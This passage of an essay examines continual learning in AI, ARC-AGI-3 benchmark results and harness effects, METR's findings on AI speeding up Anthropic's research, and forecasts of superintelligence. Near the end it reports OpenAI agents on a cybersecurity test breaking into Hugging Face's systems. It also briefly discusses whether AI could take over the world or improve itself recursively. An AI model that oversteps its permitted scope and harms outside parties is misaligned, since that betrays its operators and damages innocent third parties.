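These results are good, and better than expected given the earlier finding that demonstrations are a poor way to teach facts. But the method takes about two and a half times as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning. It also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion parameters, apparently because a model that small learns too little from the example in its input to be a useful teacher. And a person learns far more than three skills in a first year at work, where nobody divides the lessons into separate tasks or writes a demonstration for each.

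### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark, tests how quickly a system learns something new. Its simple games are played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols. They assumed only basic knowledge, such as objects, basic geometry and simple physics, based on the theory of core knowledge. A system therefore has to experiment, work out the goal and then plan how to reach it.

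The score depends on how many actions the system takes. Thinking doesn't count as an action. For each level it completes, the score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the number a typical successful human player took. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. A system can't score more for a game than the weight of the levels it completed, however fast it was. Official tests also stop a system that has used five times as many actions as people need. If people need ten actions for each level, this gives:

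| Performance in a five-level game | Score |
|---|---|
| All five levels in 10 actions each | 100% |
| All five levels in 20 actions each | 25% |
| All five levels in 50 actions each | 4% |
| First four levels in 10 actions each, fifth not completed | 66.7% |
| First level in 10 actions, no others completed | 6.7% |

A low score can therefore mean that a system solved very little or that it solved everything slowly. The foundation says that people can solve all of the games, but by this it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

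When the ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on the games the foundation withholds for testing. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions.

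OpenAI had already found a reason for such differences when it investigated its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work the game out again at every turn. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. At one character per cell, that limit allows about 42 pictures of the grid. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of dropping old material, used compaction, which summarises the earlier part of a long conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

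ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the other one uses OpenAI's own context management. Astra also has settings for how much it reasons before each action:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
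| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different settings, so comparing them directly is slightly misleading. With the setting held constant, better memory added 36 points at maximum and 45 at high. With the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model that can't reason privately has to reason in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

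Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the criticism that the 99.9% relied on a proprietary harness that rival developers can't use. That is a reasonable objection when comparing companies. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts settings that weren't developed for the benchmark and are open to all of a provider's customers, as long as testers report them clearly. The higher score is more relevant to whether a model can learn on the job, because an employer is unlikely to make an assistant forget its reasoning after every action.

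Astra's weights stayed the same throughout, so its result strongly supports Amodei's view, at least for tasks this short. With maximum reasoning and OpenAI's context management, it used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels. It also kept very compact notes in a shorthand it invented, recording details such as the turn, its position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it was facing.

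Notes can also be written as a program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had older models write each game's rules as code, check the code's predictions against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. A wrong note then shows up as a wrong prediction, which is an improvement on prose. But the researchers reported the 99% score themselves, on the easier public games, and they replayed low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result. Harnesses built by people who have seen some of the games can also fail on others. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game and 0% on another game.

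Some of the progress may come from practice before the test. Developers can train models on thousands of similar games, and Claude Opus 5 came out after the format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. This is consistent with training on similar puzzles but doesn't prove it. The article gives no result for Astra on those games.

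ARC-AGI-3 is also a weak test of lasting learning. People can finish most of the games in a few minutes, and the score doesn't depend on whether the player remembers anything the next day. Remembering wouldn't help much anyway, because the designers made the games as different from one another as they could, whereas the bookkeeper's second month is easier because so much of it resembles the first. The designers treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions.

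## What do these routes imply for when superintelligence arrives?

In his 1950 paper, Turing estimated how long it would take to write an adult mind by hand. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". They would have to work almost every day, since 60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 × 10⁹. Turing proposed the child machine as a quicker way.

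He also predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with that much storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

Computers reached the storage Turing allowed, 10⁹ binary digits or 125 megabytes, earlier than he predicted, and by 2000 an ordinary home computer had many times that on its hard disk. The ability to pass as human in conversation took longer. In 2014, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges at an event in London, but the pose excused bad English and odd answers. A more convincing result came in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. The interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular kind of person. A Llama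 model with 405 billion parameters, which takes up about 6,500 times the storage Turing allowed, reached 56%.

Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late, and by neither of the methods he had considered, which were writing a program's knowledge by hand and raising the program like a child. Fooling someone for five minutes is far from superintelligence, for which he gave no date. He only hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields".

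### How long would an education take?

A machine might get through a child's education much faster than a child, because it can read and practise in simulations at high speed. But it can't hurry a conversation with a teacher, or find out today what a garden will look like next year. A simple formula shows how much this matters. It is only an illustration with invented figures, not anybody's forecast. Suppose an education takes a person E years, a share f of it has to happen in real time, and the machine goes through the rest s times faster. The machine then needs

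T = E × (f + (1 − f)/s)

years. With E = 15 and s = 1,000, this gives:

| Share in real time (f) | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 years |
| 0.2 | 3 years |
| 0.01 | 2 months |
| 0 | 5½ days |

The real-time share soon decides almost everything. If f is 0.2, making the fast part another thousand times faster saves only about four days.

The routes differ mostly in what share of the learning has to happen in real time. Reading text takes almost no real time. A large language model gets through LeCun's 400,000 years of reading in a few months, roughly a million times as fast as a person. Recordings of a child's life are also quick to replay. But a robot learning in a real kitchen has to wait for water to boil, and an assistant that learns a job from its customers has to wait for them to use it.

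The formula also assumes that a machine learns as much from an hour of experience as a person does. The curiosity-driven agents in Crafter had far more practice than the adults and still explored worse. If a machine needed 100 times as much experience as a person, the two months would become 16 years and the three years would become 300 years. In this example, the kind of better learner Sutskever is looking for would save far more time than faster chips.

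### Copies and pooled experience

Only one machine has to go through the education. Every new doctor has to study medicine from the beginning, but a developer can copy a trained model's weights, so a million copies need no more schooling than one. Copying doesn't shorten the time it takes to educate the first machine, however.

Pooling could bring that date forward. If many copies gather experience in different places at the same time, they can share out much of the real-time part. Some of it still has to happen in order, because nobody can see the results of a decision before making it. Call this share r, and let k be the number of copies:

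T = E × (r + (f − r)/k + (1 − f)/s)

With f = 0.2 and r = 0.05, using 100 copies shortens the three years to about nine months, and using a million copies still takes about nine months. Both estimates also assume that developers can merge what the copies have learned, which is easy if the lessons are in notes but hard if they are in weights.

The formula leaves out the time it takes to find a learner that can benefit from such an education. Turing's proposal is 76 years old, and researchers have spent most of that time looking for methods. The developmental roboticists had lessons and tests but no system that learned well from them. Lenat's forecasts failed in a similar way, because Cyc never reached the stage of learning mainly by reading. If a working method is 20 years away, at the far end of Sutskever's range, whether the education takes two months or three years hardly affects when superintelligence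 arrives.

Most of the disagreement about dates is therefore about how long the search will take. Some people think it will be long because everyday competence is hard to achieve, while others think AI will soon do much of the searching.

### Is everyday competence the bottleneck?

LeCun thinks human-level AI will need data from the real world, and Marcus and Davis think scaling up language models won't give them reliable common sense. These arguments are mainly about what AI lacks, but Patel also gave a date for his. In 2025, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work.

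In Deep Forest's *15 Years to AGI?*, Bharath Ramsundar, who works on AI for chemistry, lists five things that AGI would need: robust common sense, intuitive physics, a body, long-term planning and continual learning. By common sense he means that AGI shouldn't routinely make mistakes a ten-year-old would find silly. His company has to check that its language models don't invent carbon atoms. He thinks the odds are slightly better than even that 15 years of research will be enough.

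Those odds are hard to justify if the five problems are independent. Each would need about an 87% chance of being solved for the chance of solving all five to reach 50%, but Ramsundar also sees a reasonable chance that continual learning will still be a problem after 15 years. His estimate makes more sense if progress on one problem helps with the others. He also grants that something without a body could reasonably count as AGI, which would leave fewer problems to solve.

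The common-sense part of the case has weakened since Ramsundar wrote, when GPT-5.2 was current. The best models now do about as well as careful people on short questions with hidden constraints, though they are less reliable with pictures and in long projects. Continual learning looks like the more serious obstacle, because the methods that change a model's weights have so far been tested on only a few lessons at a time.

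Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, makes a different argument for delay. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded on 2 July 2026, he supposes that a company has trained a superintelligent system in a data centre, with no limit on how clever it can become. He compares it to a brilliant new graduate. It would be the best applicant for an entry-level job in any field, but Apple shouldn't make it chief executive. It wouldn't know the company's culture, nobody would have learned to trust it, and it wouldn't have lived through a business cycle in the job. Ord thinks it might take between six months and 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the job.

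He accepts that pooled experience, simulations and more efficient learning could shorten this delay. But no number of copies can experience events that haven't happened yet, and AI itself would be changing the conditions in which a company operates.

This is a good argument about jobs with slow feedback. It applies much less to work such as programming, where a system can try something and see the result within minutes. The argument also depends on what superintelligence means. If a superintelligence has to far exceed the best people in nearly every intellectual field, Ord's graduate isn't yet superintelligent in the fields where it still needs experience. The delay then comes before superintelligence arrives, whereas on Ord's definition it comes afterwards.

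Ord's median date of 2038 is for transformative AI rather than superintelligence. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world and has at least doubled the pace of scientific and technological progress. He thinks it could plausibly arrive much later or, less probably, within nine months.

### Could AI automate research first?

The statistician Olle Häggström (2021), in *Häggström hävdar tio år!*, argued that AI might become dangerous without common sense. He begins with people who point to an AI's silly mistake and conclude that AGI must be far away. In his view, "common sense" tends to mean whatever people still do better than machines. If so, machines will show failures of common sense until the day AGI arrives, whether that is one year away or fifty, and finding such a failure is not evidence for either date over the other.

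This is right about a single failure. But a system can have common sense, in the narrower meaning of everyday knowledge and its use, while still being worse than people at other things. The rate of failures can also fall, as it has on SimpleBench, which is some evidence of progress.

Häggström's more important claim is that AI may not have to match people at everything before it can improve itself. An AI camera operator once followed a linesman's bald head instead of the football, and people are worse than machines at chess, but neither fact shows who would win a struggle for control. That depends on which abilities the struggle requires. He thought building better AI was probably one of them and language was another.

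Häggström gives the example of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze to marked places. Every human player soon notices that a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. An AI system reached superhuman skill at Sokoban, apparently without learning this. Häggström says nobody has given a clear argument for why the same couldn't happen with a bigger task, such as taking over the world.

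One reason to doubt Häggström's claim is that a program playing Sokoban can start again when it gets a box stuck, and it can try millions of moves. Somebody who overlooks a hidden constraint while trying to seize power may not get a second attempt. Parts of AI research are much more like Sokoban, because a system can change a training program, run it on a small model, read the score and try again. The claim is therefore more plausible for self-improvement than for taking over the world, although a system that had improved itself enough might no longer have the weakness.

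Turing wrote that a machine might help to write its own programs, which he called a possibility of the near future. He also compared minds to atomic piles. In a small pile, each neutron that enters causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough one the disturbance grows. The same distinction applies to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. If each improvement leads to another half as large, the total is twice the first, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, but if each leads to another at least as large, the total has no limit. Ord thinks recursive self-improvement will probably not cause explosive growth of this kind, but he considers it credible.

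### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training isn't the cause. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, tentatively 80%.

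*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's conclusions. METR's researchers saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but they weren't confident, because their view had changed several times as they received more detailed information. Anthropic told them that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that it would soon do more by itself.

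The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, unlike choosing what to research next.

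Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported a much larger effect, saying they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR had already given reasons to distrust such answers. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) said a staff survey was little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

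The figures of 12 and 2 could both be right if AI speeds up only some of the work. By the same formula used for schooling, if AI makes part of the research 12 times as fast and the whole becomes twice as fast, the part that hasn't sped up must be about 45% of the original work. Even infinitely fast AI would then make the whole only 2.2 times as fast, unless it also took over some of that 45%. The calculation is rough because not everyone used the newest model and its effects may not have reached the benchmark scores yet. But it shows why a large gain for each researcher needn't lead to an equally large gain for the company.

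Outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

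In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

### Evidence from elsewhere

Data from other companies look less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts with OpenAI and Google figures on how well AI does real work inside those companies. Many forecasts rely on a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks the model can complete with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, the horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts predicted. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that a program can mark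 as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

He uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because it hasn't published comparable figures. His findings and METR's can both be true, since they concern different companies and measures. AI that fails on long tasks can still save researchers a great deal of time on short ones. But his evidence makes it risky to assume the assistants will soon be able to run the research alone.

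AI has gone further where a program can check the work. Inc. Russia reports that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had prepared with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof had more than 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. A week later, a specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology completed a series of technical checks, which the proof passed. The institute that offers a prize for the proof had not yet recognised it.

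If the proof holds up, it is a strong example of what Häggström had in mind, because a proof doesn't require everyday knowledge about things like car washes. But the proof doesn't show that AI can choose what is worth proving. Ord had made this point in July, noting that mathematics has infinitely many true statements and somebody has to pick out the interesting ones. He thinks much depends on whether progress in AI comes mostly from many small adjustments, which current models may be able to make, or from rare new ideas.

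The evidence supports about half of Häggström's position. AI is speeding up AI research even though it still has lapses that would surprise most people. But human researchers set the goals and catch the mistakes, much as doctors did with MYCIN, so nobody has shown that the research would go on without their common sense. The evidence for his claim about danger is stronger. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face. They did real harm without being generally intelligent, although breaking into a company is much easier than taking over the world.

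### The forecasts compared

Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to 2050, but they are about different things. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published its latest dates in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives the institute's definition of AGI. The dates below from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, are from July.

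| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | A "weakly general" system that passes a set of tests, including a Turing test and Winograd schemas | August 2028 |
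| Metaculus | A general system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world and has doubled the pace of science | Median 2038 |
| Superforecasters | AI that outdoes the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost | Median 2047 |
| AI experts | The same | Median 2050 |

Only the second row describes something close to superintelligence. A system that fits the first row could in principle be superhuman at AI research and still recommend walking to the car wash to get a car washed.

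The last two medians, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The typical expert gave that an 80% chance, so the experts' figures together imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

The AI Futures Project assumes in its dates that nobody will deliberately slow progress very much. That assumption may not hold, because Amodei called for such a slowdown in September, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him.

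The project's forecasts have changed quickly, but in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had moved only slightly. Their preferred method was to estimate how many times faster AI makes programmers, subtract one, and measure how long the result takes to double. If AI makes programmers twice as fast, the first doubling makes them three times as fast and the second makes them five times as fast. They extended the trend to the point where a company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI.

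METR's report changed their minds. The measured pace was 0.9 above the old rate of 1, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would account for a pace 1.7 times the old one. Even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of this by November. They then used several methods to estimate when superhuman AI researchers would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 |
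| Extend the trend in how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each point on the capabilities index speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Use their earlier model, but keep only the runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement between the five methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all depend on recent data from the same company, and several depend on METR's estimate. If the true acceleration is 1.3, at the low end of what METR expected, AI's share of it gives a pace of only about 1.24. The last method has a further problem. When something happens that a model gave a very low probability, the model may be wrong, and then even the runs that match what happened are a doubtful guide to what comes next. Lifland and his coauthors looked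 for the reason their model had failed but came to no firm conclusion.

Mowshowitz accepts much of their case but thinks they go too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also lists Patel among those who updated their forecasts after METR's report, so Patel may no longer hold to the 2032 date. Ord and the institute's panel made their estimates before the report.

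Past accuracy favours earlier dates to some extent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most and experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest its own median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to make the panel's dates earlier, but not necessarily by decades. Forecasters who underestimate next year's benchmark scores may still be right that high scores don't make a system better than most experts at their jobs.

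Some prominent forecasts are too vague to compare. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, but it doesn't define AGI. Lee complains that the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, also gives no definition for its last prediction for the coming year, "AGI 2027". Benaich marks his predictions each year, but this one will be hard to mark without a definition. He counted two of the previous ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

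### If continual learning were solved

Patel's 2025 date would move most, because it was a forecast of exactly this ability. Ramsundar's list would lose one item, probably the hardest. The institute's panel should also move its dates earlier, because a system can hardly outdo the best professionals in most office work unless it can learn how a particular office does things or manage just as well with notes and a long input.

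The forecast for superhuman AI researchers would change less, because much of the feedback in AI research comes quickly and a company can keep its records in a form that models can read. An AI that retained what it learned from every experiment might still develop better research taste, which Lifland and colleagues treat as a main limit. Continual learning should matter more for getting from superhuman AI researchers to AI that is better than experts at virtually everything, since many experts learned their jobs from clients, patients or colleagues.

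The Metaculus dates might hardly change, because neither question requires the system to remember what someone told it days earlier. The weaker question does require it to learn an Atari game from limited play.

None of these forecasts seems to treat continual learning as a separate step with its own date. The AI Futures Project's summary covers trends in research taste, automation and speed. A breakthrough in continual learning would affect these trends only after it had begun to speed up research, so the forecast would reflect it late. The institute did ask its panel which factors would enable or block AGI, but its dates are judgements collected from panelists, who may each have weighed continual learning differently or not at all. The same is true of the crowd forecast on Metaculus.

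Ord comes closest to modelling this, because he separates the time needed to build a very intelligent system from the time the system then needs to learn a job. Solving continual learning would shorten the second period, perhaps to months for work with quick feedback. It would help less in his example of a chief executive, who would still have to wait for the next recession to learn how the company copes with one.
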